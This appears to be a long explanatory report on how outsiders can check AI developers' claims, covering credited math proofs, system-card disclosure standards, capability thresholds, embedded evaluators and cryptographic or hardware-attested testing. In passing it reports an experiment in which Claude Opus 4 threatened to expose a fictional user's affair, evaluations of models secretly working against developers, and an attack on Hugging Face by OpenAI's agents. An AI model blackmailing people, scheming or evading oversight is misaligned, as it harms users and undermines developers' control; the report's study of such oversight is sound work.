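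There is much less evidence about what Alpöge and Claude each contributed. Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math's Most Famous Problem?* (2026) summarises Alpöge's account. According to him, he had been planning for the problem since his student days and steered the work towards the right setting, and Claude then supplied the step that he expects to astonish other mathematicians. He wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". This generous assessment may be accurate, but it comes from an employee of the company that sells Claude, one day after the company's shares began trading. Alpöge called the timing "horrible" and said that the cynical explanation was false. Anthropic declined to comment, and the note doesn't specify which version of Claude he used. Without seeing his conversations with Claude, an outsider can't tell whether a less expert user could have got the same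 proof.

Anthropic had said in August that it was working on the hypothesis with Claude and did not expect Claude's methods to lead to a proof. This may have been a fair judgement at the time, since the timeline in Alpöge's note starts on October 6.

### Problems chosen in advance

Developers usually don't announce an attempt at a proof until it has succeeded, so, as with other feats, readers don't learn how many attempts failed. OpenAI said that each of its ten August results had cost less than $2,000, but Willison (2026) noted that the company did not say how many problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them.

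Choosing the test problems beforehand avoids this. In February 2026 a group of mathematicians released First Proof, ten unpublished problems from their own research, and gave AI systems a week to solve them. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reports that an internal model attempted all ten. OpenAI first claimed six solutions and then at least five, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems*. The correction was embarrassing, but readers knew that the score was out of ten.

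Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős test is larger. It uses open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and Epoch fixed both the problems and the budget in advance. Astra solved 2 of 68, or about 3%, with a 95% Wilson interval of 1% to 10%. The August results came from an internal version of Astra. If that version had succeeded at the same rate on the August problems, ten solutions would have taken about 340 attempts. At $2,000 per attempt, each solution would have cost about $68,000, including failed attempts. The problems and budgets differ, so the true figure could be far from this, but OpenAI's announcement didn't give readers the information needed to calculate it.

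OpenAI disclosed more in October, when it said it had posed roughly 4,000 problems to the model. If each of the 372 families corresponds to one problem and the proofs hold up, the success rate is about 9%. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the unsolved problems as well, which would also help show who came up with the questions. Some of the solved ones are so specific that several mathematicians doubt anyone at OpenAI thought of them and suspect the model posed them itself. A model that chooses its own questions can get a high success rate by choosing ones it can answer.

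### Who discovered the enzyme system?

Biology has no equivalent of Lean, and confirming a discovery takes laboratory work. Credit can be just as hard to settle. In September 2026 Anthropic said Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system. According to The New York Times, a research group in Copenhagen then said it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. Both statements can be true, because "helped discover" can mean anything from having the central idea to making small improvements to someone else's.

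If the discovery came from the group's own conversations with Claude, a reader could work out what Claude added by comparing the group's messages and dated laboratory notes with Claude's replies and finding where each important idea first appeared. Unlike the spies in the GTG-1002 campaign, the scientists have a reason to publish their side of the record. If the discovery came from someone else's session, the question is whether unpublished work had reached the model by another route, as Buckmaster asked about Navier–Stokes. The evidence for that would be in Anthropic's records.

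## What system cards disclose and leave out

Developers keep much of the evidence for their claims in internal records and publish a summary of it in the system card. The format grew out of the model card, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019 for documenting machine-learning models. Dhar and colleagues point out that the 2019 template predates today's general-purpose models. It includes no instruction to link each ability to a benchmark, prompt and scoring rule, and it has no dedicated section for safety tests.

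Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview has about 245 pages. It briefly describes the training data, and also covers the release decision, tests related to weapons and AI research, cyber tests, benchmark scores and staff impressions of the model. The longest part, about 90 pages, covers alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as its developers intend. Another 39 pages cover the model's possible welfare. The cyber section has only seven pages, although Anthropic withheld the model largely because of its cyber abilities. Much of the other cyber evidence is in Carlini and colleagues' separate technical account.

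Developers don't share a common layout for model documentation. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) examined the documentation of five leading models and 100 model cards from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and found 947 different section names. Information about how to use a model appeared under 97 labels. A reader who can't find a result in a card may therefore struggle to tell whether the developer left it out or put it somewhere unexpected.

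### What the standards ask for

In August 2025, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed 28 criteria for reporting benchmark tests of chemical and biological abilities. A report earns half a point for meeting the minimum version of a criterion and a full point for the complete version. The information has to be in the report itself, so a developer gets no credit for details that appear only in a benchmark's original paper. The criteria most useful for checking a claim are these:

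- Checkpoint: which version the developer tested, and whether customers get the same one. If not, full credit requires an estimate of the difference in ability.
- Elicitation: the prompts, tools and sampling method and, for full credit, the limits on time or tokens. The report must also say which safeguards were active.
- Human baseline: how many people took the test, their qualifications and scores, how much time they had and what they could look up. A developer without a baseline must explain why and offer another comparison.
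- Runs: the number of runs behind each score, the margin of error, and the results of any major variations on the test.
- What would change the conclusion: which results would have led the developer to a different judgement, and whether it registered them beforehand with the public or a credible outsider.

None of the criteria requires the developer to report how many runs it left out. A developer that ran a test ten times and averaged five of the runs could truthfully report five. The criterion on variations comes closest, because the developer must either report any tests of variations or state that it did none.

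STREAM grades only how a test is reported, so a report on a badly designed test can get full marks if it gives readers enough information to notice the flaws.

Evaluation Cards, which Reuel and colleagues released in June 2026, use software to collect published results and show what is missing, so developers don't have to fill in a form. The software traces each score to a specific measurement. For example, it traces "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH" to accuracy on the advanced part of the MATH-500 benchmark, as reported by Artificial Analysis. It also shows who reported each result and flags missing test settings, incomplete documentation, and differences that make scores hard to compare. The median benchmark had 10.7% of the documentation the software looks for.

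Evaluation Cards have no required fields, and they leave it to separate registration systems to record commitments made before a test. They can show that a setting is missing, but only the developer can supply it.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applies the STREAM standard to three reports from spring 2025, for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all of which predate the standard. Of the 23 criteria compared, 16 were met at least in part by at least one report, and the other seven were met by none. No report included an example question, a full description of elicitation or a concrete account of what would have changed its conclusion. For any single test, the Gemini report met at most 5 of 19 applicable criteria, and the Opus 4 report at most 11 of 23.

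### The cyber section of the Mythos Preview card

McCaslin and colleagues think extending STREAM to cybersecurity would be relatively straightforward. The table below applies STREAM's main items, plus one on unreported runs, to the cyber section of the Mythos Preview card. Anthropic ran three tests of its own: CyberGym, the Firefox exploit test, and Cybench, a set of 40 challenges from hacking competitions. The section also summarises work by outside testers.

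| Item | Verdict | What Anthropic discloses |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | Present for its own tests, partial for outside ones | The final version for its own tests; an "early snapshot" for the outside ones, with no estimate of the difference |
| Safeguards | Partial | Safeguards were on unless stated otherwise; no count of refusals |
| Number of tasks | Present, except for Cybench | All 1,507 CyberGym tasks and 50 Firefox crash categories; 35 Cybench challenges, without saying which five are missing |
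| Elicitation | Partial | Sampling settings and a tool for thinking between steps; no full prompts or token limits |
| Human baseline | Absent for its own tests | One outside estimate that an expert would need over 10 hours for a simulated attack |
| Number of runs | Present | 10 per Cybench challenge (30 for older models), 1 per CyberGym task, 5 per Firefox category |
| Margin of error | Absent from the text | None |
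| Variations | Partial | The Firefox test without the two easiest bugs; nothing comparable for the other tests |
| Unreported runs | Absent | A claim to beat earlier models across an "internal evaluation suite", without a list of its tests |
| What would change the conclusion | Absent | No result that would have led to a general release |

Anthropic also disclosed that its Cybench grader had marked some successful answers as wrong, so scores it had published earlier may have been too low. A reader could not have discovered this fault.

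The gaps do little to weaken the main claim, that the model is very good at cyber tasks, because if Anthropic elicited the model's abilities poorly, its true ability is even higher. The same gaps would be a serious problem if Anthropic were claiming that the model lacked an ability. They also weaken the comparison with Opus 4.6, since readers can't tell whether Anthropic put equal effort into eliciting both models' abilities.

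The last row matters most for judging the decision to withhold the model. Anthropic states that its Responsible Scaling Policy, which contains its capability thresholds, did not require this decision, so no published cyber threshold explains it. Two months later, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with the restricted Mythos 5, which scored modestly above Mythos Preview on cyber tests. Fable 5 has extra safeguards that hand cyber requests to the weaker Opus 4.8, so better safeguards rather than lower ability made the general release possible.

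### From test results to threshold statements

To decide whether a model has reached a capability threshold, a developer defines a dangerous ability in words, chooses tests that stand in for it, and judges what the results mean. Easy tests are mainly useful for ruling an ability out. Suppose that a model with the dangerous ability passes an easy test 99% of the time, that a model without it passes 60% of the time, and that the developer initially considers the two equally likely. If the model fails, the chance that it has the ability drops to

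0.01 / (0.01 + 0.40) ≈ 2%

If it passes, the chance rises only to

0.99 / (0.99 + 0.60) ≈ 62%

Once a model passes the easy tests for an ability, those tests can no longer rule the ability out, but the developer still has no proof that the model has it, so "cannot rule out" is accurate.

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level of cyber ability, as defined in its safety policy. On September 1 it classified the model as Critical. The August statement would be false only if OpenAI already had results that ruled that level out, such as Astra failing tests that any Critical model would pass, despite good elicitation.

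The Critical classification is a claim about the model itself. Testers could refute it by removing Astra's safeguards, asking it to carry out the kinds of attack that define the level, and showing that it fails even with strong elicitation. Customers can't do this because their version refuses such requests. They would also need to know which results OpenAI had decided in advance would count to tell whether new evidence or greater caution led to the change. Reed and colleagues noted in 2025 that OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" for such judgements internally, and recommended sharing them more publicly.

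Anthropic's policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, make and use weapons that could cause a catastrophe. It reaches CB-2 if it can significantly help, for example, a moderately resourced team with expert support to make weapons far more damaging than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. In June 2026 Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 but judged that it had not reached CB-2.

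Treating a model as CB-1 is a precaution. According to *Behold Mythos!*, deeplearning.ai's summary of the release, Anthropic found it "difficult to say" whether people with undergraduate-level knowledge could use Mythos 5 for such weapons. A trial in which they got no further with the model than with older tools would be evidence against the CB-1 classification, but it would not make Anthropic's statement false, because the company had not claimed certainty.

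The CB-2 judgement is that the model lacks a capability, so one clear success could refute it. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran a trial in which biology PhD graduates tried to construct catastrophic scenarios with the model's help. All their plans had critical flaws, and so did the plans the model made alone, but experts consistently produced largely feasible plans. If the participants had matched the experts, that would have been strong evidence against the judgement.

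Whether a model reaches CB-2 depends on how the definition is read. Anthropic conceded that on "a very literal reading", Mythos Preview and many other models already gave the relevant groups significant help by making them more productive. It chose a higher bar, help comparable to constant access to a world-leading expert, and said it would probably revise the policy to match. By June it called the judgement on Mythos 5 "much less clear" than for earlier models. It also thought that without safeguards the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", which is close to the wording of CB-2. Someone who reads the policy literally could accept all of Anthropic's test results and still conclude that Mythos 5 had reached the threshold.

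### The criticism of 2025

In 2025, critics argued that companies' evaluation reports mostly did not support their conclusions that models were safe enough. OpenAI tested o3 with four sets of questions on biological knowledge and troubleshooting. The model did well on one set that was nearly saturated, and it matched or beat experts on the other three. OpenAI still judged that o3 was below the threshold for meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, but did not explain which results would have put it above that threshold.

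Other reports left out context needed to interpret the scores. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's biology and chemistry scores with those of earlier Gemini models but not with human scores. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other sources, the model scored higher than the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the rest. One of these comparisons favors the model because the experts had taken a harder version of the test.

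The format of a test can also hide progress. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test that required choosing one answer per question. SecureBio, which made the test, later used a harder version that required finding every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1. The easier version may have been saturated. SecureBio published its recommended method only after OpenAI's report, so OpenAI had not ignored it.

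Critics also had evidence that developers' tests failed to draw out their models' full abilities. On one set of cyber tasks, other researchers raised the score Meta had reported from 5% to 100%. Meta was right that the model lacked dangerous cyber abilities, but its tests had not established this. Google DeepMind raised a score on AI research tasks from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when it counted several attempts instead of one. On part of RE-Bench, another test of AI research skills, Anthropic got a score of 0.24 from Claude Sonnet 3.7, although METR had already got 0.51 from the older Sonnet 3.6.

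Developers have some good reasons for saying little. A detailed biology question could help an attacker, and publishing a test can put it into future training data. Elicitation methods may be commercially valuable or reveal ways around safeguards. McCaslin and colleagues accept these reasons. Under STREAM, a developer loses no points for blacking out the name of a pathogen in an example question, or for showing the sensitive details to an independent body that vouches for them in the report.

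Secrecy is a weaker excuse for omitting human scores or for not saying what results would have changed a conclusion. Telling the public that a score above 60% would lead to more testing wouldn't help anyone make a weapon. A developer might fairly answer that it weighs many kinds of evidence and can't reduce the decision to one number. Reed and colleagues agree that rigid rules may be premature. They suggest that developers instead publish an indicative set of results that would worry them, and explain any later changes to it.

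### How far later cards answer it

Later cards address the complaint about elicitation better than the one about thresholds. For its chemical and biological tests of Mythos Preview, Anthropic studied the model's failures and rewrote the prompts to address them. It tested several checkpoints, including a version without the usual refusals, and reported the highest score on each automated test. It also added trials with people, which show more about how much a model helps in practice than multiple-choice questions do.

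Thresholds became less prominent in system cards. Earlier cards labelled some tests as able to "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous ability. Under the policy version it adopted in February 2026, Anthropic must still say whether a model has crossed a threshold, but it puts more weight on an overall risk assessment. It wrote that Mythos Preview had saturated many of its most objective tests. That left it with evidence from trends, which it called noisy, and staff reports, which it called subjective.

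The Mythos Preview card's assessment of AI research shows how much can depend on such judgements. Anthropic's threshold was two years of progress in one year. Its measure of general ability had been rising 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where Anthropic split the trend. Anthropic said the threshold had not been reached, because human researchers, not AI, had produced the advances behind the rise. It based this on interviews with the people involved, which it called its most direct evidence but also the evidence it was "least able to substantiate publicly". It gave outside reviewers more detail.

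Anthropic had a second argument. Staff estimated on average that the model made them about four times as productive, but research also needs computing power, so Anthropic calculated that overall progress was less than twice as fast. It said that doubling the speed of progress would take a productivity gain about ten times larger, or roughly 40-fold. Suppose that progress speeds up by a factor of u^e when productivity rises by a factor of u, where e is a constant. Then 40^e = 2 gives e ≈ 0.19, and a fourfold gain speeds up progress by

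4^0.19 ≈ 1.3

If e were 0.5, the same fourfold gain would exactly double the speed and reach the threshold. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on how much progress responds to extra productivity. Anthropic cited its best estimates of this but did not state the figure with its conclusion. It acknowledged being less confident than for any earlier model.

Reed and colleagues noted that in spring 2025 some companies had not published reports for their flagship models, and others had disclosed too little about chemical and biological tests for a useful comparison. McCaslin and colleagues say that safety teams sometimes had only hours or days to consider results before a launch, and STREAM asks developers to state how long their teams had.

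Disclosure still varied between developers in late 2025. Mamirov and colleagues scored the documentation of 50 models, giving 45% of the weight to safety evaluations and critical risks. Microsoft, xAI and Anthropic scored about 80%, while most providers scored below 60%. The scores don't measure whether the developers' tests are sound. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and published its system card the same day. It was Anthropic's first card for a model it was not making generally available. Anthropic has continued to publish cards for later models, including one for Fable 5.1 dated September 1, 2026.

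### Fable 5's invisible limit

A card can also disclose something that users could not otherwise discover. In the original card for Fable 5, published on June 9, 2026, Anthropic said that it would make the model less effective at helping people with developing advanced language models, such as designing specialised chips or building the systems that train a model on large amounts of text. Willison (2026), an AI blogger, quoted the passage from the 319-page document the next day, after another writer had pointed it out.

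For cyber and biology requests, users could see when a different model took over from Fable 5. For AI development requests, Anthropic would change the user's prompt, adjust the model's internal activity or use a small amount of extra training, without telling the user. It estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Anthropic said it didn't want to speed up rivals who might build equally risky systems with weaker safeguards.

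Researchers protested. Neither affected users nor outside testers could tell a deliberately weakened answer from the best the model could produce. If a test triggered the limit, the testers would have underestimated Fable 5's ability to do AI research, and repeating the test would not have revealed the cause.

Anthropic reversed the decision within 48 hours, according to thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. It said it had chosen invisible safeguards because they could be narrower and ready sooner, whereas visible ones take longer to make robust because people can probe them for weaknesses. "We made the wrong tradeoff," it told Wired in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced, and it apologised. Anthropic now visibly redirects flagged requests to Opus 4.8 and gives API users a reason for the refusal. Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals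 altogether.

Anthropic replaced the passage in the card on June 11 and recorded the change in its changelog. The limit on AI development remains, but users can now see when it applies.

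## Outside evaluators, audits and technical proof

System cards often include results from outsiders, such as the unnamed testers who examined an early snapshot of Mythos Preview. In an outside evaluation before a release, the evaluator and the developer first agree on what to test. The developer then supplies one or more checkpoints, decides which safeguards to switch off and which internal documents to share, and sets a deadline. The evaluator runs the tests and writes a draft, which the developer checks for confidential material before publication.

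Outside evaluators work to tight deadlines. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, lists about a week for most of METR's work on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two weeks for its work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, tested two versions of GPT-5.5 in eight days, and the UK's AISI received an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 seven days before launch. Rushed evaluators are more likely to miss an ability than to report one the model lacks, so short deadlines most weaken claims that a model can't do something.

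Testing only an early version can also understate a model's capabilities, as AISI's first report on Mythos Preview did for the version that Anthropic's partners had. OpenAI said in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) that outside assessors received both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates of o3. Some evaluators also get information about the company. When METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 pilot report on sabotage risk, Anthropic gave it internal documents, written answers to questions and interviews with key employees.

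When a developer reviews an evaluator's draft report, it can have evidence removed even if the conclusions stay the same. METR (2025) examined how OpenAI had assessed the risks of gpt-oss, its downloadable models. METR had recommended clear criteria for OpenAI's capability thresholds, and to discuss how OpenAI responded, it compared OpenAI's published paper with an earlier draft. OpenAI considers drafts confidential and asked METR to remove the comparison. METR removed it and told readers it had, so they know that evidence is missing but can't judge how much it mattered.

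Evaluators differ in who can stop them from publishing and who pays them.

| Evaluator | How it gets the model | Who controls publication | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Voluntary agreement with the developer | AISI, for its own reports; developers also quote its findings in system cards | UK taxpayers |
| CAISI, its US counterpart | Voluntary agreement, or a public download | CAISI, for its own reports | US taxpayers |
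| METR | Agreement with the developer | METR, after a confidentiality review | Donors; developers supply access and tokens |
| Commercial testers | A contract, usually with the developer | Whoever the contract names | Usually the developer |

The two government institutes don't depend on developers for money, but they need developers to give them access to models that aren't public. CAISI could test models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2025 without permission because anyone can download them. Brundage and colleagues credit both institutes with finding safety problems that the developers of other models fixed before release.

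METR says in *Featured Research* that it accepts no compensation for its evaluations, though companies have provided access and tokens. Commercial testers have larger budgets and weaker publication rights. The data company Scale AI became an evaluator for CAISI's predecessor in 2025. According to Scale AI's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI*, developers could test a model with Scale and then choose whether to share the results with the government. A developer that sees its results before choosing can withhold the bad ones.

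### The auditing proposal of January 2026

Brundage and colleagues want audits to replace these separately negotiated arrangements. They define a frontier AI audit as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both require "deep, secure access to non-public information". The proposal covers models no more than a year behind the best, including those a company uses only internally.

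Most current assessments fall short of this because they rely on public information and public products. Outsiders can rarely establish from these what the exact test conditions were, whether the conclusions generalise, or whether someone softened or withheld bad findings. Evaluators with private access work under contracts that the public seldom sees, and the developer substantially influences the timing, scope and publication of their work.

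The proposal grades audits by how much the auditors still have to take on trust. It calls the grades AI Assurance Levels, or AALs.

| Level | What auditors can examine | What they can conclude | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly a particular system, with heavy reliance on information from the company | Whether claims about that system hold up, if the company's information is right | The best current practice, proposed as a baseline for all frontier AI |
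| AAL-2 | More non-public information, including about the organisation | How large the risks are across the company, with less reliance on its statements | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | More of the company's systems and processes, with more direct checks | The same, with fewer assumptions | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough to detect deliberate concealment | That the company has not deceived them in any way that matters | Not yet feasible |

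If a developer reports a high benchmark score, an AAL-1 auditor might rerun the test on the checkpoint the developer supplied. An AAL-2 auditor might also search internal records for worse runs that the developer left out. Only an AAL-4 auditor could rule out that the developer had faked those records or swapped the checkpoint.

Brundage and colleagues also want conclusions to expire when their assumptions no longer hold, for instance after the developer updates the model. The proposal is demanding, and they accept that costs rise with each level. It also needs standards to audit against. An auditor can confirm that a company followed its own policy, but if the policy's thresholds are vague, the public learns little from that.

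### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same pledge on September 12. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station permanent examiners inside the largest banks. However, banks can't choose or dismiss their examiners.

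Amodei had said evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control". But as late as October 5, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control over publication, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval rights over whole reports.

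Ten days later Anthropic announced terms with METR that were much closer to the pledge. Six METR employees have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* lists customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture as off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can object to these publicly without revealing the redacted text.

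METR is the only evaluator in the highest of Anthropic's three tiers of access. Evaluators in the middle tier get less information but have similar publication rights. Those in the lowest tier do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

OpenAI announced pilots with four organisations on November 16, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The main arrangements at the two companies are as follows.

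| Evaluator | Subject | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Narrow redactions |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological chapter of the August risk report | Anthropic must approve the report |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developers | Redactions, and restrictions on using what employees say |
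| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Redactions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Redactions, and no results on models used only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | It will publish lessons, but writes mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, published unusually detailed terms for its assessment pilot with OpenAI. Its staff get six weeks on site from early December, with access to raw records of the models' reasoning. OpenAI must approve each person and decides on requests for more access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says this access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It will also examine at least one internal-only model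 but can't publish those results, although OpenAI's board-level safety committee will receive the complete report.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, has six people at OpenAI for four months. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, they can talk only to employees OpenAI has authorised, though they can suggest others. They can publish important information from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, they can say so and explain how this limits their conclusions.

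NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) calls the pilots "much more restrictive" than Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, complained that none of the evaluators could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where employees discuss their work. OpenAI answered that no standards for such evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program* (2026). thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* welcomes the pilots but points out that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

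By early December the dispute had reached Apollo, whose head of research, Alex Meinke, said that OpenAI had reduced the agreed scope to one part of one model's training. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, said that this was only the initial access and that Meinke had misrepresented it. He said the evaluators had access to the company's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards for its answers), transcripts, monitors and staff. Neither side named a specific request that OpenAI had refused, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), so outsiders can't tell who is right about the terms.

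Apollo has to assess whether training gave the models no incentive to subvert their developers, whether strong tests fail to elicit subversion, and whether the models never attempted it during internal use. Scope matters a great deal because each claim is that something is absent, and finding no problems in one training run is little evidence about the others. Nightingale predicts that Apollo will probably have to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion.

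### Independence and capacity

The companies choose their evaluators, and some evaluators have other business with them. The first evaluator Anthropic named was Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, is leading the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess. Goodfire is also in an awkward position, since thezvi cites a report that OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the idea down.

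Refusing payment, as METR and Transluce do, removes one pressure on evaluators, but they still need access, and a developer can give less of it to an evaluator that has embarrassed it. The best evidence of METR's independence is what it has published, including its finding that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic gave METR greater access after that review, but evaluators can't rely on every developer to respond that way. Brundage and colleagues propose standard contract terms, disclosure of financial ties, and a body to supervise the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees company auditors in the United States.

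Few people do this work, and many of them are connected. The auditing proposal has six authors who worked at METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, organizations that stand to gain from a demand for audits. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, once worked at OpenAI. People who share friends, former employers and beliefs about AI may overlook the same things, and an evaluator hoping for a job at a laboratory has a reason to be lenient. The usual reply is that few others have the skills. Brundage and colleagues suggest waiting periods before people move between evaluators and laboratories, and OpenAI's protocols include such periods. Waiting periods don't address shared assumptions, so evaluators from other fields are also needed.

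Close contact with outside evaluators can be risky for employees too. In October OpenAI fired three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Whoever is right, employees who fear dismissal will tell evaluators less.

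Outside evaluators can also have more material than they can review. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," said Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. In the investigation of the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, for example, three researchers had six days on site and delegated much of the reading to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

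A team of six can still learn useful things about common problems from a random sample of transcripts, but very little about rare ones. If one transcript in 1,000 shows some kind of misbehaviour, reading 3,000 gives a 95% chance of seeing it, by the same formula as for repeated attempts at a benchmark task. If only one in a million shows it, the chance falls to 0.3%. The calculation assumes that the team recognises misbehaviour when they read it and draws the sample from the full set, so it doesn't apply if the developer picks the transcripts.

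### Proving a score without showing the model

Cryptography can replace some of this trust in people. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it. Here the secret is the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its answers. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) apply the method to test scores in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*. It works roughly like this:

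1. The developer publishes a cryptographic commitment to the weights, which fixes the model.
2. The developer and the outsider agree on the questions and on the program that marks the answers.
3. The developer runs the test and records the calculation as a long list of equations between whole numbers, with the weights as hidden values.
4. The developer's software produces a proof that weights matching the commitment satisfy all the equations and lead to the announced score.
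5. Anyone can check the proof, which takes far less work than the test did. They learn the score but not the weights.

Checking can be cheap because a random test catches almost any false calculation. Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. Suppose a developer claims that A × B = C, where each matrix has 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns. Redoing this by the schoolbook method takes 10,000³, or a trillion, multiplications. The checker can instead pick a random column of numbers, r, and test whether

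A(Br) = Cr

That takes about 300 million multiplications. Proof systems do arithmetic modulo a prime p, and if C is wrong, a check with a random r misses the error with probability at most 1/p. For a 20-digit prime, this is at most one in 10^19. Zero-knowledge systems run such checks on hidden values, so the checker never sees the matrices.

Producing the proof is the slow part. Sun, Li and Zhang (2024) reported in *zkLLM* that they could prove one complete run of a model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes, with a proof smaller than 200 kilobytes. At 15 minutes each, proofs for a test of 1,000 questions would take more than ten days. Cyber tests are even harder to prove because the model uses other software hundreds of times, and the proof must either cover that software or take its responses as given.

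### Letting the chip vouch for the test

Secure hardware is much faster. Some processors can run a program in a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that even the machine's owner can't normally read or alter. A test inside one has these steps:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret signing key into the chip and publishes a certificate that lets others recognise its signatures.
2. The developer and the tester agree on the harness and grader, and each keeps a fingerprint of the software.
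3. The chip loads that software and signs a statement of its fingerprint. Both parties check it before sending anything secret.
4. The developer sends encrypted weights, and the tester sends encrypted questions. The software decrypts both inside the protected area and computes their fingerprints.
5. The model takes the test, and the chip signs the score together with the fingerprints of the model, questions and software.
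6. Outsiders check the signature and compare the fingerprints with those that the two parties published.

An audit can be set up so that the developer never sees the questions and the tester never sees the model's weights. ARC Prize would then no longer have to show its hidden puzzles to the companies it tests. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built a prototype for *Attestable Audits* and ran standard benchmarks on Meta's Llama 3.1. In *Confidential Computing on nVIDIA H100 GPU*, Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024) found that this kind of protection slowed most typical queries by less than 7% on Nvidia's H100 chips.

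However, everyone has to trust the chip. In 2025, an attack called TEE.fail extracted signing keys from up-to-date Intel servers using equipment that cost less than $1,000. The attack required physical access to the machines, which a developer has if it runs the test in its own data centre. A data centre that neither party controls would be safer, but developers may hesitate to send their most valuable weights there, even encrypted.

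Both methods prove only that a particular model got a particular score on a particular test. Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness and 99.9% with another, and either method could certify both results. Neither method shows how many other runs the developer discarded, unless the developer has to register every run in advance. They also can't correct for a badly designed test. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* reports that in 2025 AISI criticised many tests for scheming (a model secretly pursuing its own aims) because they lacked hypotheses and control conditions. In one of Anthropic's experiments, Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose a fictional user's affair after researchers had deliberately closed off its other options. A proof could show that Opus 4 wrote the threat, but not that it would blackmail anyone in ordinary use.

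## How claims are corrected and what errors cost in reputation

By the time someone finds a mistake in a published claim, many readers have already read the claim and moved on. A correction can reach them, or at least people who look the claim up later, only if it leaves a record they can find. Corrections of claims about AI models take five main forms.

| Form | Example | What a later reader can find |
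|---|---|---|
| Silent edit | OpenAI's changes to Astra's launch scores | The new figure; the old one only in archived copies |
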